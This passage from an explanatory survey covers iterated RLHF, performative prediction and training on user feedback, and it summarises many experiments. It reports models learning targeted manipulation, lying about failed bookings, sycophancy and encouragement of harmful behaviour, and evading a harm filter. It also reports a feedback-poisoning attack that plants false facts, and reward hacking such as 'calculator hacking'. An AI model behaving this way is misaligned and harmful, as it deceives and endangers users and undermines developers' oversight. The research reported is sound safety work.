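Here s is the sensitivity, which limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The smoothness m limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and c measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most s · m / c. If any of the conditions fails, retraining can go on without ever settling. In the simplest case, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

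To extend the flattery example in the same way, suppose each point of reward for flattery in one round raises the log-odds that users prefer it in the next by k. If a developer trains only on users' preferences, then w_next = 1.39 + k · w_current. With k = 0.5, the weight on flattery settles at 2.77, and users prefer the flattering answer 94% of the time. With k = 1, the weight rises by 1.39 every round without limit. But if curated data gets half the weight in training and annotators' preferences don't change, the flattering answer is preferred in at most 65% of the mixed comparisons, even if every user prefers it. The learned weight on flattery then can't exceed 0.62, whatever the value of k.

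Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies feedback too strong for the original theorem. Suppose the outcome is a sum of a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and b times the model's own prediction. Retraining with squared error and a penalty δ on large predictions gives

new prediction = (stable signal + b · old prediction) / (1 + δ).

This converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. The predictions end up proportional to the stable signal. Hardt concludes that if clicks on a platform depend 90% on where it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality.

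A stable signal is not necessarily a good one, though. In the flattery example, it is the liking for flattery that users had before they used the chatbot, and retraining would settle on that. Hardt's result about ranking also assumes that feedback is equally strong for every item. If feedback is stronger for some items than for others, the settled predictions can rank items differently from the stable signal.

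### Which assumptions fail for language models

Wolf and colleagues applied the original theorem to repeated RLHF. A reward model would be stable if it stayed the same after the developer optimised a policy against it, collected judgements of that policy's answers and retrained. It would not be overoptimised, because it would still be the best fit to the judgements of the optimised policy's answers. But they argue that the sensitivity condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that reinforcement learning finds. In the table above, for example, the policy went from flattering 12% of the time to 88% when the learned weight moved by 0.4 points.

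Neural networks also violate the original theory's assumption that the loss curves upward around a single minimum, because many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) deals with part of this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice would produce the same data, but a chatbot's users change over time for many reasons.

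The theory also assumes that the developer observes every outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study systems that learn outcomes only for the people they accept, as a lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans. They show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on the observed cases can undermine convergence. Chatbot developers have a similar gap in their data, because users react only to the answers they were shown, and most users don't react at all.

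When these conditions fail, the guarantee no longer holds, but the loop will not necessarily run away. Wolf and colleagues suggest that developers may still get close to the guaranteed behaviour by changing the procedure. A stronger KL penalty is one candidate. With β = 1 instead of 0.1, the same change in the flattery weight would move the policy only from 45% flattery to 55%.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, make a more pessimistic argument specific to RLHF. A change in the policy affects its future reward by changing both which answers the current reward model scores and the data on which the next reward model trains. Standard algorithms account only for the first effect. According to Gauthier and colleagues, a policy trained this way exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces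 the errors. They call this alignment collapse. Their remedy adds a correction for the policy's influence on the next reward model, and it prevented collapse in small simulations and in an experiment with a one-billion-parameter language model.

This seems to contradict Schulman's example of repetitive answers, which retraining was supposed to correct. Whether retraining corrects an error or entrenches it may depend on the reward model's capacity. In Gauthier and colleagues' small experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued. A larger reward model might be able to learn the correction.

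The remedy also depends on accurate labels. In the basic derivation, retraining compares each answer's score with its true value. An overrated answer therefore loses its advantage in the next round, and a policy that takes this into account has less incentive to write it. But if the labels come from users who like being flattered, retraining raises the scores of flattering answers, and a policy that takes future reward models into account would have even more incentive to flatter.

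### Users' selections as a hidden reward

A developer can end up training on users' preferences without building a reward model from them. People who ask a chatbot for code or a travel plan tend to post online the answers that worked, and a later model may train on them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that fine-tuning on outputs selected this way is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992.

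REINFORCE generates answers and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

average of R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where R is the reward and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that most increases the log-probability of answer y. Let R be 1 for every answer that users keep and 0 for every answer they discard. The discarded answers drop out of the average. What remains is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on the kept answers would move the parameters, multiplied by the share that users kept. If they kept 52 answers out of 1,000, the reinforcement learning step would be 0.052 times as long as the fine-tuning step but would point the same way.

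Web pages also contain answers from older models. If these make up a share q of the kept answers, the effective reward for a kept answer is proportional to

(1 − q) + q · π_old(y | x) / π_now(y | x).

With q = 0.5, an answer that the old model gives twice as often as the current model counts 1.5 times as much as one that both give equally often.

The proof covers only the direction of a single step. Fine-tuning takes many steps on the same data, and after the first one the answers no longer come from the model being trained. The proof also does not establish where repeated selection leads, but a simple calculation can illustrate it. Suppose users keep 40% of flattering answers and 10% of plain ones, and each new model exactly reproduces the mixture that users kept. The odds of flattery then quadruple each round. A model that starts by flattering half the time would flatter 80% of the time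 after one round, 94% after two and 98% after three.

Corrêa and colleagues tested the mechanism on planning puzzles, where a program can check whether a solution works. They used Qwen3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing planetary rovers, and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid. The checking program stood in for users. The researchers combined each generation's valid solutions with those from earlier generations and fine-tuned the next generation on them. If a task had several valid solutions, they used the one with the shortest plan.

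| Domain | Tasks solved by the original model | Tasks solved by the fifth generation | Solved in all three runs, original | Solved in all three runs, fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 154.0 | 5 | 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 | 1 | 105 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 96.6 | 9 | 60 |

Most of the improvement came in the first three generations, and even the best model solved only about a fifth of the tasks in a domain. Later generations found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had at most 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

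To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers ran a control experiment in Blocksworld that trained the model on all its outputs, valid or not. The fifth generation solved 79.3 tasks after training on 4,017 solutions, while the version trained only on valid solutions solved 154 after training on 356. Selection therefore accounted for most of the improvement, although training on unselected outputs helped a little, perhaps because it taught the model the format.

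Each generation attempted the same 1,000 tasks, including those whose solutions were already in its training data, so the scores can't show how much was better planning and how much was memory. Memory clearly wasn't perfect, since a model trained on solutions to 356 tasks solved fewer than half that number. The longer plans suggest some gain in skill, but new tasks would have been a better test. The paper is also inconsistent about whether each generation started from the previous one or from the original model. This matters for the comparison with REINFORCE, which assumes the model learns from its own current answers.

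Corrêa and colleagues worry most about safety. Developers cannot inspect and adjust the reward implied by what millions of people choose to keep, as they can an explicit reward, because nobody writes it down. This implied reward could push a model in the opposite direction from its safety training, and a bias in the selection could build up over generations. The experiments did not test this. The checking program was always right and its only preference was for short plans, and the researchers measured no safety-related behaviour. The proof supports part of the worry, because it applies to whatever users select for. The strength of the effect in practice depends on how much of a new model's training data consists of selected outputs, and on how much later RLHF counteracts it.

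### How fresh data stabilise the loop

Research on image generators had already connected selection with RLHF. Midjourney, for example, shows users four images for each request, and people pick one to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a loop in which the generator produces K candidates, a user picks one with a probability that rises with its reward r, and the next generator trains on the picks. The paper's term for this selection is curation, although users do it rather than annotators. When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by e^r and rescales. After t rounds, the factor is e^(t · r).

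RLHF reweights outputs by a factor of e^(r/β), so t rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t. Selection therefore behaves like RLHF with a KL penalty that weakens every round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises toward its maximum while its variance shrinks to zero, so in the limit the generator produces only outputs with the highest reward.

The result changes if the developer mixes real data, or outputs from the original model, into every round. Users' picks still raise the average reward above its starting level, but the generator cannot drift arbitrarily far. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on its KL divergence from the reference data when picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates per request. With four candidates, picks must make up less than a quarter. The limit loosens as their share approaches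 1/K, and the theorem does not apply beyond that.

They illustrated both cases with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When selection favoured aeroplanes and the generator trained only on selected images, it soon produced almost nothing else. In another test, selection favoured images that a classifier could identify confidently, whatever their category. The proportions of the categories still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose before levelling off.

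Real data must keep arriving in sufficient proportion to what the model generates. Hardt calculates the effect for language models without selection by users. If each new model trains on 10% fresh human text and 90% text from its predecessor, the difference between the model's text and human text shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven. If the developer keeps all earlier data and adds the same 10:90 mixture to the pool each round, each further halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. This calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect training. It also concerns generated text that a model learns to imitate, so it doesn't apply directly to the old human comparisons that Anthropic and Meta kept.

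Users' tastes can change along with the model. Ferbach and colleagues assumed a fixed reward, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' preferences drift slightly toward the model's current output. Without reference data, the outcome depends on the starting point, and any kind of output with a large enough initial advantage takes over. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 and simulated users who initially liked aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially liked cats, cats took over. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data in each round, all the categories stayed close to equal from either start.

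Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to a single outcome from every starting point, but their condition is very strict. When users choose only moderately sharply between outputs (τ = 1), selected outputs must make up less than 0.3% of the training data. For the much sharper choices in their experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion, yet the loop was stable with 10%. The theorem shows that a safe proportion exists but gives no useful estimate of how much curated data a developer needs in practice.

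The content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four vulnerable categories above 8% of the output. A reference set with equal numbers of every category failed when it made up half the training data, but one designed for this purpose succeeded when it made up only a third. This suggests that chatbot developers should choose curated prompts and judgements to counter the specific drift that user data are likely to cause. Training on reference data also preserves any faults in those data, so if annotators favoured long answers, the model would keep giving them.

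### Incentives to change the users

A system rewarded for pleasing people can serve the preferences they have or give them preferences that are easier to serve. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For instance, a recommender that drives away everyone except football fans is left with users who are easy to predict. The incentive to cause such a shift may have no effect on a system's behaviour under one training method but begin to shape it when developers switch to another.

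The inner loop gives the policy little incentive to change its users, because the policy gets no reward if a user is easier to please next month. The outer loop can create that incentive even if the reinforcement learning algorithm stays the same. Suppose a developer trains several candidates, tests each on real users for two months and keeps the one with the most thumbs-up clicks. A candidate that has led its users to enjoy flattery will tend to win, so the developer ends up selecting for changes in users even if the policy did not plan them.

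The length of the measurement therefore matters. Changing users' tastes doesn't improve a model's score when they compare two answers on the spot, but it can when the test measures satisfaction or retention over a long period. Methods that optimize directly for Perdomo and colleagues' optimum also reward changing tastes, because they treat the model's influence on people as a legitimate way to lower the loss. Ordinary retraining doesn't account for this influence, but the model can still drift, as in the flattery example.

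An incentive to manipulate users does not guarantee that a model will learn to do so. Training has to find a strategy that works, the strategy's effect on users must be large enough to show up in noisy data, and another strategy, such as giving better answers, may earn more reward. Researchers have trained models that manipulate simulated users, so training can find such strategies in at least some settings. Krueger and colleagues argue for controlling the incentives themselves, because developers can then discourage whole classes of manipulation without having to foresee each one. In the outer loop, that might mean basing rewards on judgements from annotators who have not been using the product, but developers would then lose information that only users have.

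A deployed model can also affect people whose data the developer does not collect. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of feedback. Control feedback turns what a system observes into an action, as when a chatbot reads a prompt and answers it. Behaviour feedback uses data to change the policy, as retraining does. Exogenous feedback occurs when the surrounding domain changes in response to the system. If students begin to hand in essays that a chatbot has praised, teachers may change their assignments, and the next round's prompts will then be different, even those from students who are new to the chatbot.

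Lambert and Calandra connect the outer loop of RLHF with exogenous feedback. They take the idea from *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), which describes companies' repeated deployment of algorithms as "human-driven RL". On this view, staff who observe users, adjust the reward and release the algorithm again are doing reinforcement learning by hand, even if no algorithm optimises the whole cycle. Gilbert and colleagues argue that checking outputs after release is not enough, because the risks begin with the choice of what to reward and what to observe. They propose that developers record these choices in a public "Reward Report" and revise it as the system and its surroundings change.

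The concept of exogenous feedback classifies effects but does not predict them, and the effects are difficult to measure. Users' prompts may change between rounds because of the chatbot, but also because of the school calendar, press coverage or the arrival of different users. An A/B test can show how one version changes its own users relative to another, but not an effect on society that reaches both groups, such as a new kind of homework. Measuring such an effect would require comparable schools, workplaces or regions without the product, which become harder to find as more people use it.

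## Laboratory experiments that repeat the loop

In a laboratory, researchers can run the outer loop several times from the same starting point, changing one step to see what difference it makes. Doing this with human raters would be slow and expensive, so most experiments use a model in their place. This makes quality easy to measure, but it also leaves out much of what makes real users hard to learn from.

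### A reward model in place of people

Experiments usually replace human labellers with a "gold" reward model, as Gao and colleagues did to study overoptimisation. Their gold model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters. The proxy reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. This difference in size represents the difference between a reward model and the people it imitates.

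Gao and colleagues calculated what repeated rounds should achieve but did not test this. Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment, using prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters on these choices, always from the same initial checkpoint, and then trained a policy against it with PPO for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the gold model scored the policy's answers to 2,000 instructions that neither model had trained on.

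They set the KL penalty at β = 0.0001, which did almost nothing to prevent the policy from overoptimising. Even at a KL divergence of 200, the penalty would reduce its reward by only 0.02 points. Each configuration went through four rounds, and nearly all had eight runs with different random seeds. A four-round run took about 35 hours on a single data-centre chip, plus 18 hours for the gold model's scoring, which helps explain why nobody runs these experiments with large models.

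Wolf and colleagues compared several ways to carry information from one round to the next:

| Decision | Options they tried | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train the reward model on | The latest round's; all rounds' together; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's | All rounds' together |
| Which reward model to optimise | The latest; the average score of all so far; the lowest score any of them gives; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
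| Where to start the policy | The original fine-tuned model; the previous round's policy; a point between the previous round's start and end | The original fine-tuned model |

### Why pooling old and new comparisons helped

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, all three ways of choosing comparisons kept the score positive at those divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, and its advantage was clearest at divergences between 50 and 200.

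Pooling also gave the fourth reward model 4,000 training comparisons instead of 1,000. Wolf and colleagues think the extra data explain its advantage, but they did not test this by running a single round with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers. However, the reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons in each round also prevented the collapse. Fresh comparisons therefore helped even without a larger dataset, which agrees with what Bai and colleagues found with crowdworkers at Anthropic.

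The value of extra comparisons falls quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, all from one fixed policy. They trained reward models of different sizes on the labels, used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. The gain over an average answer grew roughly in line with

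√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 brings the same improvement as going from 4,000 to about 18,000, or from 18,000 to about 94,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy labels, so the exact shape is uncertain. Both curves flatten early.

Aouad and colleagues also derived how far a policy can safely move. The best KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer who pools data for years can loosen the KL penalty only a little. They did not test human labels, train policies, or let the answers improve from round to round. Their result describes what a developer gains from more labels on the same policy's answers, which is the baseline for judging any repeated procedure.

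### Diminishing gains and bad starting points

For most of Wolf and colleagues' methods, the improvement shrank after three rounds. One reason may be that each round adds a smaller fraction to the pool. Another is that the reward model's scores had moved closer to the gold model's, leaving less to correct. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. Average scores understated it because the two models' scores could match on average but differ for the highest-scoring answers, which matter most in reinforcement learning. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores and found that they diverged again in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point.

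The most dramatic failures came from starting each round with the previous round's policy. These policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model was not enough to undo what they had learned from a worse one. Their answers had also become less varied, which left fewer alternatives to reinforce.

As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues set

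new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous trained policy,

where η is a number between 0 and 1 and the formula applies to the models' parameters. With η = 1, training simply continues. Intermediate values produced steady improvement on average, but runs that had gone badly wrong still did not recover. Going back to the original model was the safest option, although it discards useful learning along with the faults and limits each round to what one training run can achieve. It also relies on the data to carry skills forward, which is how Llama 2 came to rhyme less well.

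The ranking changed when Wolf and colleagues used reward models with 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of successive reward models, or taking the lowest score, worked nearly as well as pooling data. Results from intermediate starting points also improved. These findings are consistent with the collapses that Gauthier and colleagues saw with overly simple reward models. Advice drawn from a 70-million-parameter reward model may therefore not suit a developer whose reward model is a thousand times larger.

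The gold model made the task easier than it would be in a product. Its labels were consistent, followed the same preferences in every round and were correct by definition, so every retraining moved the reward model toward the right answer, which retraining on users' clicks is not guaranteed to do. A small policy may also be easier to contain. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Overoptimisation still occurs at full scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a release of Meta's character chatbots for which the reward model's score jumped while users' engagement fell.

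### Retraining without new information

Fresh judgements are the expensive part of a round, so a developer might hope to update the reward model without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) included this approach as a baseline. At each step of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote several answers to a prompt and the reward model scored them. The researchers labelled the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and the lowest-scoring "rejected", then retrained the reward model's final scoring layer on these pairs.

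A reward model trained on its own labels mostly reinforces its existing rankings. If it gives a flattering answer 3 points and an accurate one 2, it labels the flattering answer as better, and the Bradley–Terry loss then widens the gap. No pair directly corrects a wrong ranking, because the loss always raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the chosen answer is the one the model already scored higher.

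Huang and colleagues compared this baseline with a fixed reward model and with their own method, R2M, which also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, which gave similar results, and the results below are for one of them. The dialogue scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which automatically compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

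| Task and policy | Fixed reward model | Final layer retrained on its own labels | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Qwen2.5 3B | 22.7% | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 75.2% | 67.0% | 81.0% |

Self-labelling brought small gains in dialogue and a clear loss in summarisation. Huang and colleagues attribute its weakness to labels that come from the reward model's own scores. That cannot fully explain the loss in summarisation, because further training on ready-made preference labels before the run lowered the win rate about as much, to 66.3%. R2M did better without any new labels, which suggests that a policy's activations contain information that the reward model lacks. But R2M uses no outside judge, so it is hard to see how it would correct a mistake that the policy and the reward model share.

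Even a competent outside judge can reinforce a model's fault, because a preference label records which answer is better but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to link answer quality with an irrelevant habit. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

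In 41% of the resulting pairs, the chosen answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in 0.1%. People who judged a sample gave similar results. When two answers were otherwise alike, GPT-4.1 usually chose the one that did not mention AI. The reward model still learned to score answers higher if they mentioned AI, and after reinforcement learning the share of answers that did so rose from 19% to 100%. When the researchers made both kinds of answer equally good, mentions of AI did not become more common.

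Hahm and colleagues tried to remedy the habit with repeated RLHF, following Wolf and colleagues' procedure. This suppressed the habit only in the later of five rounds, and it lowered the quality of the answers. The link between quality and the habit was artificial and unusually strong, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident. Annotators comparing a policy's answers in pairs could easily miss the problem, since each of their choices would be reasonable.

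### Eleven rounds with human players

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) reports an experiment with people, one of the few to repeat deployment and training many times, although Lambert and Calandra call its results theoretical in their account of the outer loop. The experiment used CerealBar, a game in which two players move through a three-dimensional world and collect matching sets of cards. A person led by typing instructions, such as where to go and which card to pick up. A trained agent followed the instructions, and the leader pressed a button to approve or disapprove while watching it move.

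Suhr and Artzi did not use a reward model in the experiment. They added up the presses that followed each action, allowed 0.2 seconds for human reaction time, and converted the total to a reward of +1 or −1. An action that received no feedback could take the reward of an action up to eight steps later. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63% to 82%, and about 7% of the rewards were wrong.

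After each round, they trained the agent from scratch on all the feedback so far, together with recordings of games between people. It was much the same combination of pooled data and a fresh start that later did best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. To account for feedback on older versions of the agent, they multiplied each example's effect by

min(1, probability of the action now / probability when the agent took it).

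If the current agent would take an action only half as often as the old agent, that action counted half as much, and no example could receive more than full weight.

Over eleven rounds, players gave 46,573 instructions in 3,368 games, at a cost of about $16,000. The share of instructions that crowdworkers judged the agent to have carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The average game score rose from 3.3 to 5.3. Progress began to level off after the sixth round, possibly because the agent's neural network had reached its limits.

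The players were learning too, which could have made the agent look better than it was. Suhr and Artzi therefore brought back the first agent and randomly assigned players to it or to the last one, without telling them which they had. The first agent now got 70.4% of instructions right, almost four points more than when it was new, and the last got 83.6%. They estimated that about a fifth of the apparent improvement came from the players. A chatbot developer who compares user satisfaction from year to year without retesting the old model would attribute the whole improvement to the new model, including any part that came from users learning.

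The instructions also changed. The share that asked for one card at a time rose from 81.5% in the first round to 88.7% in the last, and players referred less often to landmarks such as trees. Suhr and Artzi suggest that players were developing strategies and perhaps learning what the agent could do. Each round's data thus depended partly on earlier agents, as the theory of performative prediction assumes.

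In a second experiment, they compared several versions of the procedure over five rounds. The version that ignored disapproval learned more slowly, and by the fourth round it was right 76.8% of the time, against 81.0% for the version that used both kinds of feedback. An agent that began with only a quarter of the human recordings improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, but players rated 2% of its first-round games positively, and a company could seldom release a product that so few customers liked in order to learn from them.

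CerealBar's players were unusually good judges because they could see each mistake as it happened and, since both partners shared the score, had no reason to reward bad play. They were also paid to take part. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom may never find out whether the answer was right, and may prefer a comforting one.

### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

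In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when users approve of answers that harm or deceive them. They started with Llama 3 8B, an open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, another language model supplied the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the first model on those reactions. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely, without needing paired answers or a reward model. They repeated this until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

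The model learned different harmful strategies in four settings:

- Users in a therapy-like conversation wanted support for destructive behaviour, such as drug abuse or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
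- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although most of them were nearly absent at the start. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviours.

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with only 2% of users doing so, and gave every user a short background description. The model learned to encourage those 2% and continued to give the rest appropriate advice. The descriptions of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when other details distinguished them.

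A small minority can have this effect because the policy's answers depend on each user's messages, so it can treat the 2% differently from the other 98% and get approval from both. A developer who looks at average behaviour would see almost nothing wrong. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

One of the two kinds of safeguard Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety data into every round. Even when this made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

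The second safeguard was a filter, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed those where it judged the model's behaviour harmful, whatever the user had clicked. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the overt cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

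Reading the model's reasoning helped only a little. When the researchers let a trained model write out its thoughts before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as in the user's interest. They call this motivated reasoning and caution that what the model wrote may not reflect how it reached its answer.

These experiments show that training on user reactions can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it would. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that one of the settings, in which users had good experiences after harmful choices, was unrealistic. User approval was also the only reward in the basic experiments, whereas a developer would normally combine it with other rewards. The researchers did not test real users because repeated deployment would have been costly and, in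 these settings, ethically difficult.

One advantage of simulation is that others can repeat it. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) used a language model as a "reproducible stand-in" for deployment, with 400 conversations in each of four rounds. But if every simulated user is the same language model with different instructions, a policy may learn that model's quirks, and new simulated conversations would not reveal the problem.

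Paid annotators can be exploited too, but they usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model they judge. The model can therefore learn what persuades annotators in general but cannot easily adapt to each one. Williams and colleagues note that annotators who write the prompts themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, are an exception.

### Votes cast in bad faith

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one person with an ordinary account could deliberately change what a model tells everyone else. Their simulated attacker could send prompts and vote on the replies, but could not access the training system or write the model's answers. The developer then trained the model on those votes together with harmless feedback from other users.

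This was enough to make models with about 7 billion parameters repeat false claims to other users, including invented facts and fake financial news. It could also make them more likely to write insecure code. The effect carried over to prompts unlike the attacker's, and the models' general abilities hardly changed, so a routine test of them would not have revealed the attack. Hillel and colleagues conclude that preference training can alter what a model treats as fact, although people often assume it affects only tone and style.

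In the main experiments, malicious votes made up 10% of a training set of 2,000 examples. One user would rarely supply such a large share of a popular chatbot's feedback. Hillel and colleagues cite other research on poisoned training data, which found that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If so, a large user base offers less protection than it seems to. Their experiments do not show whether this holds for votes on a commercial product.

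The attacker's 200 examples would also fit within OpenAI's cap on each user's prompts for InstructGPT, so a similar cap on votes would not by itself have stopped this attack.

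## What user conversations contain and who leaves feedback

Experiments with simulated users show the possible effects of training on user reactions. Logs of real conversations show what people ask for and how they react, but seldom why they react as they do, because users were not randomly assigned better or worse answers. Developers use logs both to monitor deployed models and as a source of training labels, and the evidence supporting their use for monitoring is considerably stronger.

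### Monitoring millions of conversations

Staff at a large developer can read only a tiny fraction of users' conversations, so language models do most of the reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in millions of conversations. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions, discards groups that contain too few conversations or users, and summarises the rest. A model then grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how someone might still extract private information from the summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. That minimum protects users, but it would also keep a new fault with only 30 examples out of the summaries.

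Developers also use automated graders to measure how often something happens in conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used them to look for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation had this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user was handing moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm.

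Severe distortion of reality, such as confirming a delusion, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Roughly one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. Claude usually distorted reality by enthusiastically agreeing with what users already believed, and users often returned for more of this agreement.

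These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the grader's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they rarely knew what users did afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and they consider this rate a lower bound.

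### Replaying conversations through a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI predicts, before a release, how often the new model will misbehave in real use. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next answer. Graders count misbehaviour in these answers. After the release, the same graders count it in real traffic, so the team can check its forecasts.

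The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser and behaves as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the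 real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

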